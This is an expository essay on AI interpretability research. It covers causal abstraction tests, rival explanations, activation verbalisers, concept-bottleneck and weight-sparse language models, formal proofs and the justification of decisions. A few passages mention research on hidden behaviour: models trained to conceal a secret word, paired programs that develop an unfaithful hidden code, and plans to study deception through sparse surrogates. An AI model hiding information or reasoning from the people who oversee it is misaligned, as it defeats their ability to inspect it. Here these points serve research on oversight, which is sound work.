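Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the idea on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, until it solved all of them. One possible algorithm has two steps:

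1. *P* = *X* + *Y*
2. output = *P* + *Z*

To test the algorithm, they used interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one run into another. Take the sums 2 + 3 + 4 and 5 + 4 + 9. In the algorithm, *P* is 5 for the first sum and 9 for the second. Copying the 9 into the first sum changes the algorithm's output to 9 + 4 = 13. The researchers would then make the same swap in the network, using the part that supposedly holds *P*. The algorithm passes if the network also outputs 13. If that part held only *X*, the network would output 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, and if it held *Y* + *Z*, the output would be 2 + 13 = 15.

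The score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = interventions after which network and algorithm agree / all interventions tested

A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so the researchers trained a program to find the best place to intervene. The program could rotate the network's internal space, which is a linear operation, but could not apply nonlinear transformations.

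Pîslar and colleagues could find *X*, *Y* and *Z* separately up to layer 4 of 12. By layer 11, only the total was left. Between those layers, *X* + *Y* was a better description than *X* + *Z* or *Y* + *Z*, but no two-step algorithm was right for all inputs. They infer that, at the same layer, the model is further along with some sums than with others. They therefore combined several algorithms, applying each to the inputs it suited and assigning no intermediate steps to some inputs. The more inputs they tried to explain, the less accurate the combination became.

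One algorithm, whose only intermediate value was the total it output, *X* + *Y* + *Z*, scored perfectly at every layer, even those where the network hadn't added anything yet. This happened because copying everything that determines the total also copies the total. The algorithm doesn't specify the order of the steps, so the test couldn't contradict it.

### Several accounts that pass the same tests

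Accounts that contradict each other can also get perfect scores. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, *A* and *B*, is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether *A* is true without *B*, or *B* without *A*.

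Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the network and found that each matched it perfectly in several places. They also searched for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, then interpreted those parts. They found many such parts, and each had several interpretations that fitted all its activity. These accounts are incompatible because they give different intermediate steps, or different locations, for the same computation.

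The problem also occurs outside the tiny networks that researchers have searched exhaustively. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two research groups that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task. Both groups' explanations appeared valid, but they proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that any network can be matched to any algorithm if there are no limits on the kind of map used between them. The proof has two main assumptions. The network's internal state must still differ for every input, and the later layers must be able to produce every possible output from some state. A sufficiently powerful map can then read the input from the state, run the algorithm itself instead of relying on the network to run it, and select a state that makes the network give the algorithm's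 answer.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They used language models with random weights and a task in which John and Mary go to a shop, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to supply "Mary". With a flexible map, the untrained models matched an algorithm for the task in 100% of interventions, although they could not do the task. Such a match can't describe what training produced, and neither can a heat map that stays the same when a model's weights are randomised.

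### Limits on the map, and equivalent accounts

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations that Pîslar and colleagues used. A linear map can find a variable that the network has spread over many neurons, but it is too weak to run the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not apply under this limit. But they cite evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss, so researchers who allow only linear maps may overlook an algorithm the network really uses. Allowing more complicated maps raises the risk of finding an algorithm the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks.

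They found that as a language model's training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. Researchers could therefore check a perfect score by reporting how complicated a map they needed and comparing it with the map needed for the same network with random weights. If the two maps are equally complicated, the perfect score is no evidence about what the network learned.

Limiting the map would probably not remove the rival accounts of "exclusive or", because Méloux and colleagues found those by searching plain sets of neurons. They also consider whether explanations need to be unique. Any account that passes the relevant tests may be good enough for a developer who only wants to predict a network or change its behaviour. This is reasonable for engineering, but it gives up on finding out how the network reached its output, and two incompatible accounts of that cannot both be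 correct.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would choose between rivals by the standards that philosophers apply to scientific theories. A good account should be simple and should predict observations that played no part in its construction. It should also be hard to vary, which means that no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

An account patched to fit each new result would usually fail, because removing a patch would reduce its accuracy only slightly. However, different measures of complexity can rank the same accounts differently.

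One reply, from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), is to test whether two networks share an algorithm without stating the algorithm. The paper treats two accounts as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva alter parts of each network that don't affect the task, which produces variants that should still use the original network's algorithm. They then check whether a network's internal states resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The resulting score, called congruity, is 0 if the network's own variants are always closer and 1 if neither is closer on average.

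They calibrated the score on 600 networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks came from six hand-written programs, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with John and Mary, it averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different mechanisms in the two families.

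Congruity could save a lot of work, because an explanation of a small model might also hold for a larger one. But researchers can't use it to choose between rival explanations of a single network, since it only compares networks, without showing what any of them computes. To use it, they also need to know which parts of a network don't matter for the task, and Méloux and colleagues found that many different parts of a network can each seem sufficient.

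### Putting activations into words

Much of the newest work explains models in ordinary sentences instead of graphs and algorithms. An activation verbaliser is a language model that receives another model's activations (the internal values at given points in its network) and describes them in English. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents a single verbaliser for several models. It works slightly better on middle and late layers than on early ones, so it may be less useful for the first steps of a computation.

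A natural language autoencoder tests each description by trying to reverse it. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, it has two parts, both made by modifying the model under study:

1. The verbaliser reads an activation and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation.

Training proved unstable when both parts began as exact copies of the model, so developers first train them on activations paired with summaries of the preceding text, which Claude writes. The standard instruction, which *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reproduces, asks the verbaliser for two or three short snippets of text. A common score is the fraction of variance explained:

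FVE = 1 − Σ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / Σ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h* is the real activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the reconstructor did no better than always guessing the average.

A high score shows that the description contains information about the activation, but not that a person would understand it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle of describing and reconstructing worked, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple linear classifiers applied directly to the same activations were better at classifying them than the descriptions were.

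A description can also help with reconstruction by naming something that usually accompanies the real content. Suppose a verbaliser describes the feature for a 6 and a 9 as "a sum ending in 5". The reconstructor might recreate the activation fairly well, because the feature often appears before such sums. Ameisen and colleagues made the same mistake when they labelled that feature by hand, and they might not have caught it from a reconstruction score.

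A verbaliser may also add information that isn't in the activation. Some verbalisers answer questions about an activation, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) objects that their answers mix information from the activation with information learned in training. Asked how Haiku adds 36 and 59, such a verbaliser might describe carrying the 1, as Haiku did, because both were trained on text full of such explanations. The paper's remedy is to have the verbaliser describe the activation before anyone asks a question. Another model then answers from that description, which people can read and check.

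A verbaliser's apparent insight into a model may also be just a reconstruction of the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines this using models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers apply a verbaliser trained on the original model to copies with different secret words. The user's message is the same for every copy, so descriptions of the activations at that point can consistently name the right word only by drawing on the activations.

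This is a good test of whether a verbaliser can read information that isn't in the text. But the secret is planted, and in Karvonen and colleagues' test, success with planted behaviours did not carry over to natural ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

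Even a correct description shows only that the information is present, since a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. If a verbaliser's description of an activation in Haiku included a sum near 92, researchers would still have to alter that part of the activation and see whether the answer changed.

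## Language models built to be interpretable

Developers can also build a language model so that people can read part of its computation directly. Rudin recommends short lists of rules for predicting arrests, but nobody knows how to write a language model that way, so developers constrain one stage of the network or reduce the number of its connections. An explanation read from such a model might be faithful without the uncertainty of post-hoc methods. Researchers once thought attention weights already provided such explanations.

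### Attention weights

In many language models of the 2010s, a recurrent network read a text word by word and stored some numbers at each position. The model then made its prediction from a weighted average:

*c* = Σ *αᵢ* *hᵢ*

where *hᵢ* is what the network stored at position *i*, and the attention weights *αᵢ* add up to 1. If a model that judged film reviews gave "dreadful" a weight of 0.8, it looked as if that word had decided the verdict. Unlike a LIME score, the weight was also a number that the model had really used.

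In 2019, Jain and Wallace challenged this reading by looking for different weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. An invented example shows how such weights can exist. Suppose the network stores one number per position, and a negative average means a bad review:

| | "truly" | "dreadful" | "film" | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored number | −1 | −2 | −3 | |
| The model's weights | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2 |
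| Alternative weights | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 | −2 |

Both sets of weights produce the same verdict, but a heat map of the second would hardly mark "dreadful".

Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised this test the same year. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Jain and Wallace looked for alternative attention weights one input at a time, while Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to copy the original's predictions with different weights. The second test is harder because the alternative weights must come from a model that works across many inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that such models can exist, but also that some attention weights carry useful information about a model's behaviour.

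Neither test establishes what the original model did, since a second model can reach the same verdicts in a different way. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points to a more basic problem. The weights belong to positions, not to words. By the time the network reaches "film", it has already read "truly dreadful" and may have stored the meaning of all three words at the position of "film". The weights correctly show which positions the model drew on, but people used them to show which words mattered.

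Madsen and colleagues describe a similar gap in neural module networks, which answer a question by assembling a small program, such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest". Anyone can read the program, but each step is an opaque network that may not do what its name suggests. In both designs, people mistook an explanation of one component for an explanation of the whole model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to test explanations from supposedly interpretable models by the same methods and standards as post-hoc ones.

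### Predictions routed through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores its input on concepts that people have named, then calculates its output from those scores. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classifiers, which often need only a short list of concepts. A language model needs a much longer list, and even a very long one will not cover everything people write about.

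The company Guide Labs released a language model of this type in February 2026. Its announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any word it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data. A technical report followed in June, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The model works as follows:

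1. Before training, a labelling program marks passages of the training text with concepts from a list of 33,732. These range from broad themes such as sports to narrow ones such as the counting of ranked-choice ballots, and include features of style such as sarcasm.
2. A network of 32 layers turns the text so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*.
3. A concept module splits *h* into three parts: *k*, a weighted sum of the named concepts; *u*, a weighted sum of 101,196 further concepts that the model discovers during training; and a residual *ε*, which is whatever remains.
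4. A final step multiplies the parts by a fixed list of weights *W* for each possible next word and adds up the results:

score of a word = *k* · *W* + *u* · *W* + *ε* · *W*

Because the final step only multiplies and adds, anyone with the model can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a word. In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contributed most to part of the reply included "Risk and Danger" (0.017), "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011) and "Second-Person Address" (0.0064).

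The three parts always add up to *h* because Guide Labs defines the residual as *h* − *k* − *u*, so the exact sum doesn't show that the concepts fit well. A developer could split up any finished language model in the same way. The difference between such a model and Guide Labs's has to come from training, during which Guide Labs randomly removes some of the residual and often replaces the model's own concept scores with the correct labels. The model therefore has to learn to write good text from the concepts.

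To measure how far this worked, Guide Labs calculates

concept contribution = (|*k* · *W*| + |*u* · *W*|) / (|*k* · *W*| + |*u* · *W*| + |*ε* · *W*|)

The average concept contribution was just over 84% in February and 87.6% in the June report, after further training. The measure counts discovered concepts as well as named ones. If the named concepts add 1 to a word's score, the discovered ones 7 and the residual 1, the concept contribution is 89%, even though the named concepts supplied only a ninth of the score. The measure also ignores signs. If the named concepts add 4, the discovered ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is again 89%, even though the named and discovered concepts cancel out and the whole score comes from the residual.

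Guide Labs got better evidence by removing the residual from the finished model, which had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. The residual therefore probably doesn't account for most of the model's performance on those tasks, though the result doesn't show how much of the rest comes from named concepts and how much from discovered ones.

The loss in performance from building a model to be interpretable is hard to isolate. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8 for six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It beat two of them, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but was almost 16 points behind the best, OLMo 2 7B. These models also differ from Steerling in data and design. When Guide Labs trained much smaller models with and without the concept module, it found that the module reduced performance slightly and that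 the reduction did not grow with the amount of computation.

But the module in those comparisons keeps its residual. Guide Labs also trained a test model without one, which forced everything through the concepts, and it performed clearly worse. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, was about 31% instead of 36%, where guessing would give 25%. Some of Steerling's performance therefore seems to depend on the residual, which nobody can interpret.

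### What a concept's label leaves out

Leakage occurs when a concept contains information that its label does not describe. In Guide Labs' example, a concept labelled "sports" also contains information about gender. The concept's calculated contribution to each word would still be correct, and changing the concept would have the predicted effect. But if an employer used the model to assess job applications, an explanation that named "sports" would look harmless while gender influenced the result.

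Ordinary training encourages leakage because it rewards the model only for predicting the next word well, and a concept's score can take any value between 0 and 1. If a slightly higher score for "sports" helps the model choose between "he" and "she", training will tend to produce that higher score. Replacing the model's scores with the correct labels helps to prevent this, because the labels carry no extra information. Guide Labs used the labels all the time at first, then half the time, and had phased them out by the end of training, because no labels are available when people use the model.

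The company checks the labels by having another language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's label fits the words the concept promotes most. Steerling scored 3.77. This check can expose a badly wrong label, but it would often miss leakage. For example, a "sports" concept that promotes "league" and "coach" could score 5 and still carry information about gender.

A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This can't be true of the last step, where changing a concept's score changes the word scores by a known amount. The objection is stronger if it means that a concept's effect may come from something its label doesn't describe.

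Guide Labs also tested whether it could steer the model by adding a concept's direction to the internal values in earlier layers. Another language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for quality. Across 72 concepts, steering averaged 1.07 for expression and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. The company then trained the model to respond to steering, and the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. So naming the concepts did not by itself give people reliable control over them.

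The 32 layers that produce *h* remain opaque, and Guide Labs says it does not claim that people can understand the whole model. A user can learn that "Risk and Danger" contributed to the advice about savings, but not why the network activated it. Most of the named concepts are also topics rather than reasons, so the same ones would probably have appeared if the model had recommended putting everything into one stock.

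The claim about training data has become more modest. The February announcement says the model can trace an output to the training data that "drove" it. The June report says the system retrieves passages that resemble the output, and does not claim that those passages influenced it.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) constrained the whole network instead of its last stage. In an ordinary language model, nearly every possible connection between neighbouring units has some weight, so tracing one step leads to thousands of others. The researchers trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit can then draw on only a few others, which makes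 the model less likely to spread one concept across many units.

People still have to find the explanation in these models. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searches for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that can do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. The circuit must reach an average loss of 0.15, equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits in the models built to be interpretable were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

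The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Attention helps explain the output here because the researchers can also read what the network has stored at the position it attends to.

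A second circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. This suggests that the model can fail on longer texts, where the average is diluted. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a nested list has two opening brackets. In a text of 10 symbols, the average is 0.2, so the model would correctly close two brackets. In a text of 40 symbols, the average is only 0.05, so the model would wrongly close just one.

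Gao and colleagues tried longer lists on the complete model, and it did fail in this way. They also made it close too many brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. The longer lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. These failures are stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's success at its task, because the program had selected the circuit for that success, whereas nobody had used the failures to build the explanation.

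The researchers also disabled the circuits alone, and performance on the tasks collapsed. Méloux and colleagues had found tiny networks in which several parts could each do the whole job. If that were true here, disabling one part should have done less damage.

Gao and colleagues caution that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which replaces internal values with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. They worked out only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, was only partly interpretable.

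*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. But one weight can play different roles in different circuits, so describing each weight separately wouldn't explain an output.

A weight-sparse model's design makes post-hoc analysis much easier, but someone still has to do the analysis and test the result, so the model is not interpretable in the way a credit scorecard is. Gao and colleagues estimate that these models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as ordinary models of comparable ability.

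### Models trained so that people can test their explanations

Madsen and colleagues divide the field into two camps. The intrinsic camp believes that people can explain only models designed to be explained, and that such models can perform as well as any other. The post-hoc camp believes that people can also explain opaque models, even if doing so is very difficult, and that opaque models will remain more widely useful.

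Madsen and colleagues think that neither building interpretable models nor explaining opaque ones afterwards has had much success. Few companies have the expertise to build their own interpretable models, and many supposedly interpretable models are partly opaque. Researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods and then debunking them, and without guarantees nobody could recognise a faithful method if one appeared. This assessment is fair for language models but too harsh on simple models such as scorecards, and Madsen and colleagues accept that linear regression, for example, will keep its place.

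They suggest three directions between the camps. All three keep a general-purpose network but change how developers train it.

In the first approach, developers train the model so that a particular explanation method is faithful to it. For example, one program selects the important words, and a second has to answer from those words alone. Two programs trained together can develop a code. The first might keep the opening word of every good review and the last word of every bad one, so that the second answers correctly from words that explain nothing. Madsen and colleagues report that such codes often emerge. Training the programs separately prevents this, but the selections may still be unfaithful for unfamiliar inputs.

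The second direction makes faithfulness easier to measure. With an ordinary model, erasing the words that an explanation marks as important gives an ambiguous result. Removing "not" from "awful, not brilliant" leaves "awful, brilliant", and the output may change because the word mattered or because the model has rarely seen such odd text. The remedy has four steps:

1. Hide parts of the training texts and train the model to answer from what is left, so that gaps become familiar.
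2. Obtain an explanation that ranks the words of a new text by importance.
3. Hide the highest-ranked words and measure how much the output changes.
4. Try other rankings and keep the one that scores best.

The network's structure doesn't have to change, so developers can apply the method to existing designs. But a 20-word text has more than a million possible selections of words, which makes the search in the last step difficult. The winning ranking also needs a separate check, because the search chose it for its high score and, as Shanklin and colleagues showed, it may do badly by another measure. The method explains only the retrained model, so a bank that adopted it today would learn nothing certain about the loans its old model refused last year.

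The third direction is to have models explain themselves in words. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues knew of no way to make such explanations faithful, and the training methods that Cheah and others have tried since have only partly succeeded. For all three directions, Madsen and colleagues recommend starting from a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness, because people struggle to spot flaws in an unfamiliar argument that a method is faithful.

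### How far each approach has scaled

Madsen and colleagues give RoBERTa and GPT-2 as examples of models trained on partial texts. Both date from 2019 and are small by current standards. Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, is also trained on partial texts, since it learns to write by filling in hidden words. Guide Labs uses this training to explain which words of a prompt mattered, but calculates the scores with Integrated Gradients, along a path from a hidden word to the real one. Training included both ends of this path, but not the blends in between. Hiding the word and running the model again would be a more direct test.

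Steerling is also the largest of the concept models described here. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the first 1.2 trillion took about three weeks on 320 processors. The concept module makes up 4% of the model and would make up less than 1% of a frontier model, so the company considers an interpretable frontier model feasible. Guide Labs predicted most of Steerling's interpretability scores fairly well from small experiments, although the concept contribution was 87.6% instead of the forecast 91.9%. It did not predict that the named and discovered concepts would begin to overlap late in the first phase of training, and it had to correct this afterwards.

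Weight-sparse models are much further behind. Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to search a model of that level for patterns that might also occur in larger networks.

Their other plan is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate internal values between them. In an early test on a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They suggest building such pairs for narrow but important behaviour,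 such as deception. The sparse model would be a surrogate for the ordinary one, and its explanations would need the same testing as any other post-hoc explanation.

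## Proofs, scientific hypotheses and justifications that can be checked without the model

An explanation that comes with an AI model's answer can describe how the model reached the answer or give reasons to think the answer is right. The methods discussed so far all try to do the first. If a language model answers that Jupiter has the shortest day of the four planets in the earlier example, a reader can confirm this by looking up how long each planet takes to rotate. But that wouldn't show her whether the model recalled those figures, guessed or followed a hint.

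An explanation can state a true fact and still be misleading about why the model gave its answer. Saturn's day does last less than 11 hours, but the model switched to Saturn because of a professor's opinion.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A complete mathematical proof contains everything anyone needs to check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. They concern 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The release also includes formal proofs of many results and 10 summaries of the model's reasoning, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Readers can check the formal proofs, which explain the answers, without relying on the summaries, which explain the model and are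 as uncertain as any other account of a model's reasoning.

The formal proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which people can state and prove theorems. A checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier steps. An author can leave a gap by writing the keyword "sorry", or can add an extra axiom, so anyone who relies on the check needs to make sure the proof contains neither. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, so the theorems would still be proved even if all 10 summaries were wrong about how the model worked.

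OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model's failures don't affect the theorems, because a valid proof is valid however many other attempts failed. By contrast, if a drug company ran 4,000 trials and published only the 372 that succeeded, readers should suspect that the results were due to luck.

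Most of the results do not have this assurance yet. About 42% of the main ones have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, and that it also revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one of the three and a construction used in the other two. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

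Until formal proofs are available, people have to check these manuscripts by reading them, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

Even a Lean proof certifies less than it may seem to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that it doesn't certify the written proof it is supposed to translate. Their simplest example is the theorem that

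*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

A user gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof based on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The factorisation is wrong, since it gives −1 at *x* = 0, where *p*(0) is 1. The model worked out the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), in which neither factor can be negative when *x* ≥ −1, and Lean accepted its proof. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong, so labelling it "verified in Lean" would mislead readers.

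Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026, the company announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker. Another estimate differs from its Lean counterpart in both content and argument.

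They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, though not the one in the paper, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the code to know whether the theorem is true, once they have confirmed that its formal statement means what they think it means, but they have to check the paper as well if they want to learn from it why the theorem is true.

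People checking a proof also need to see it. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the mathematical soundness of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies physicists' understanding of the universe. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so no one else could check the claim.

### What a model can suggest about nature

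Scientists also use explanations of models to learn about the world. They train a model to predict something in nature, apply SHAP or a heat map, and treat the features it highlights as a discovery. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this step is unjustified even if the model predicts well and the explanation is faithful. They describe a chain:

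phenomenon *f* ← model *h* ← explanation *g*

The model approximates the phenomenon, and the explanation approximates the model. Scientists test the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and they test the explanation's faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither test checks whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

Their main example is a 2021 study in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the images and on laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the networks used the markers, as the heat maps had indicated.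 But the positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers helped the networks tell the sources apart. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

The heat maps highlighted labels on the X-rays in the same way as cloudy patches in the lungs. People could tell that the labels had nothing to do with the disease only because they were familiar with X-rays. A biologist who gets an explanation that highlights an unfamiliar gene may not know enough to tell whether to ignore it.

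The new hospitals exposed the markers, but Oh and Jin point out that some false clues hold everywhere. Suppose staff at every available hospital position sick patients differently from healthy ones. One model diagnoses patients from their lungs and another from their position:

| Patient | Model that uses the lungs | Model that uses position |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, in the usual position for sick patients | Sick | Sick |
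| Healthy, in the usual position for healthy patients | Healthy | Healthy |
| Sick, in the usual position for healthy patients | Sick | Healthy |

If patients of the third kind never appear in the data, the two models make identical predictions, and more data of the same sort will not distinguish them. A faithful explanation would reveal that one model uses position, but not whether position reflects a habit of the staff or is a real sign of illness. To find out, researchers have to obtain the missing cases, either by adding signs of disease to an image without changing the position, or by finding a ward that images everyone in the same position.

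A model might be right about every possible patient and still work differently from nature, because different mechanisms can produce the same results. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a schoolchild both get 95 for 36 + 59, but a faithful account of Haiku's parallel paths would be wrong about how the child adds. One reply is to build known causes into the model so that its structure has to match nature's. Oh and Jin answer that scientists would then have supplied that structure themselves rather than learned it from the model.

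They accept a weaker use of the explanation, as a suggestion of how the phenomenon might work. They say this suggestion still needs support from existing theory, similar systems that scientists already understand, or an experiment that could refute it, but they don't specify how much support is enough. They also acknowledge that a scientist wouldn't normally publish a claim about a mechanism based on a faithful attribution alone, so careful researchers may already follow their advice.

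If an explanation of a model suggests that a gene affects a disease, a laboratory can test that hypothesis whether or not the explanation was faithful to the model. Faithfulness may still affect how many experiments are needed. If one in five suggestions from a faithful method held up, and one in 50 from an unfaithful method, a laboratory using the unfaithful method would need ten times as many experiments for each discovery.

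### Justifying a decision without explaining it

No experiment can settle who should get a scarce kidney, because the question is partly moral. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose that the people responsible for such decisions should justify them instead of trying to explain the model.

The proposal depends on a distinction in philosophy between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In the proposal's example, John gives blood because he wants the blood service to test him for an infection. This motivating reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting blood recipients at risk.

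Babic and colleagues discuss an opaque model that ranks patients waiting for a kidney. In this example, their main one, a patient called Tom asks why he is near the bottom. They argue that an explanation from LIME or SHAP is supposed to give Tom the model's motivating reason but would not. It wouldn't be a good normative reason either, because these methods do not reliably track moral considerations. Babic and colleagues want people to assess Tom's place by asking how much he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, and how long he would live afterwards compared with other patients. Moral limits would also apply, such as a rule that race must never count. Tom can dispute most of these reasons without access to the model.

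They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and regulators, although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. An appeal court likewise examines the reasons a judge gave, without trying to discover what led her to the decision.

These comparisons are fair up to a point, but some of the paper's own examples count against its conclusion. In a footnote, Babic and colleagues accept that an appeal court would want to know whether the judge had taken a bribe. They also imagine a transparent program that allocates organs fairly, except that driving a red sports car reduces a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't always lead to trust. But someone had to understand the program to find the rule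 about cars. A hospital that looked only for good reasons might have justified Tom's low place by his age and never discovered that his car had counted against him.

The rule about race raises the same difficulty. It limits what information the model may use, so the merits of Tom's case cannot show whether the model's decision complied with it.

### Good reasons that hide a bad policy

A decision can be justified even if it is part of a pattern that isn't. Suppose a hospital has 100 kidneys and must choose between a white patient and a Black patient for each one. In every pair, one patient has waited longer and the other would live longer with the kidney. Either is a good reason to choose a patient.

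| Number of pairs | Who has waited longer | Who would live longer | Model's choice | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | White patient | Black patient | White patient | Longer wait |
| 50 | Black patient | White patient | White patient | Longer life |

The hospital can give every refused patient a true statement and a good reason. But all 100 kidneys go to white patients, whereas consistently favouring either the longer wait or the longer life would have given 50 to each group. Someone can notice that the hospital changes its reason to suit the result only by reading the letters together.

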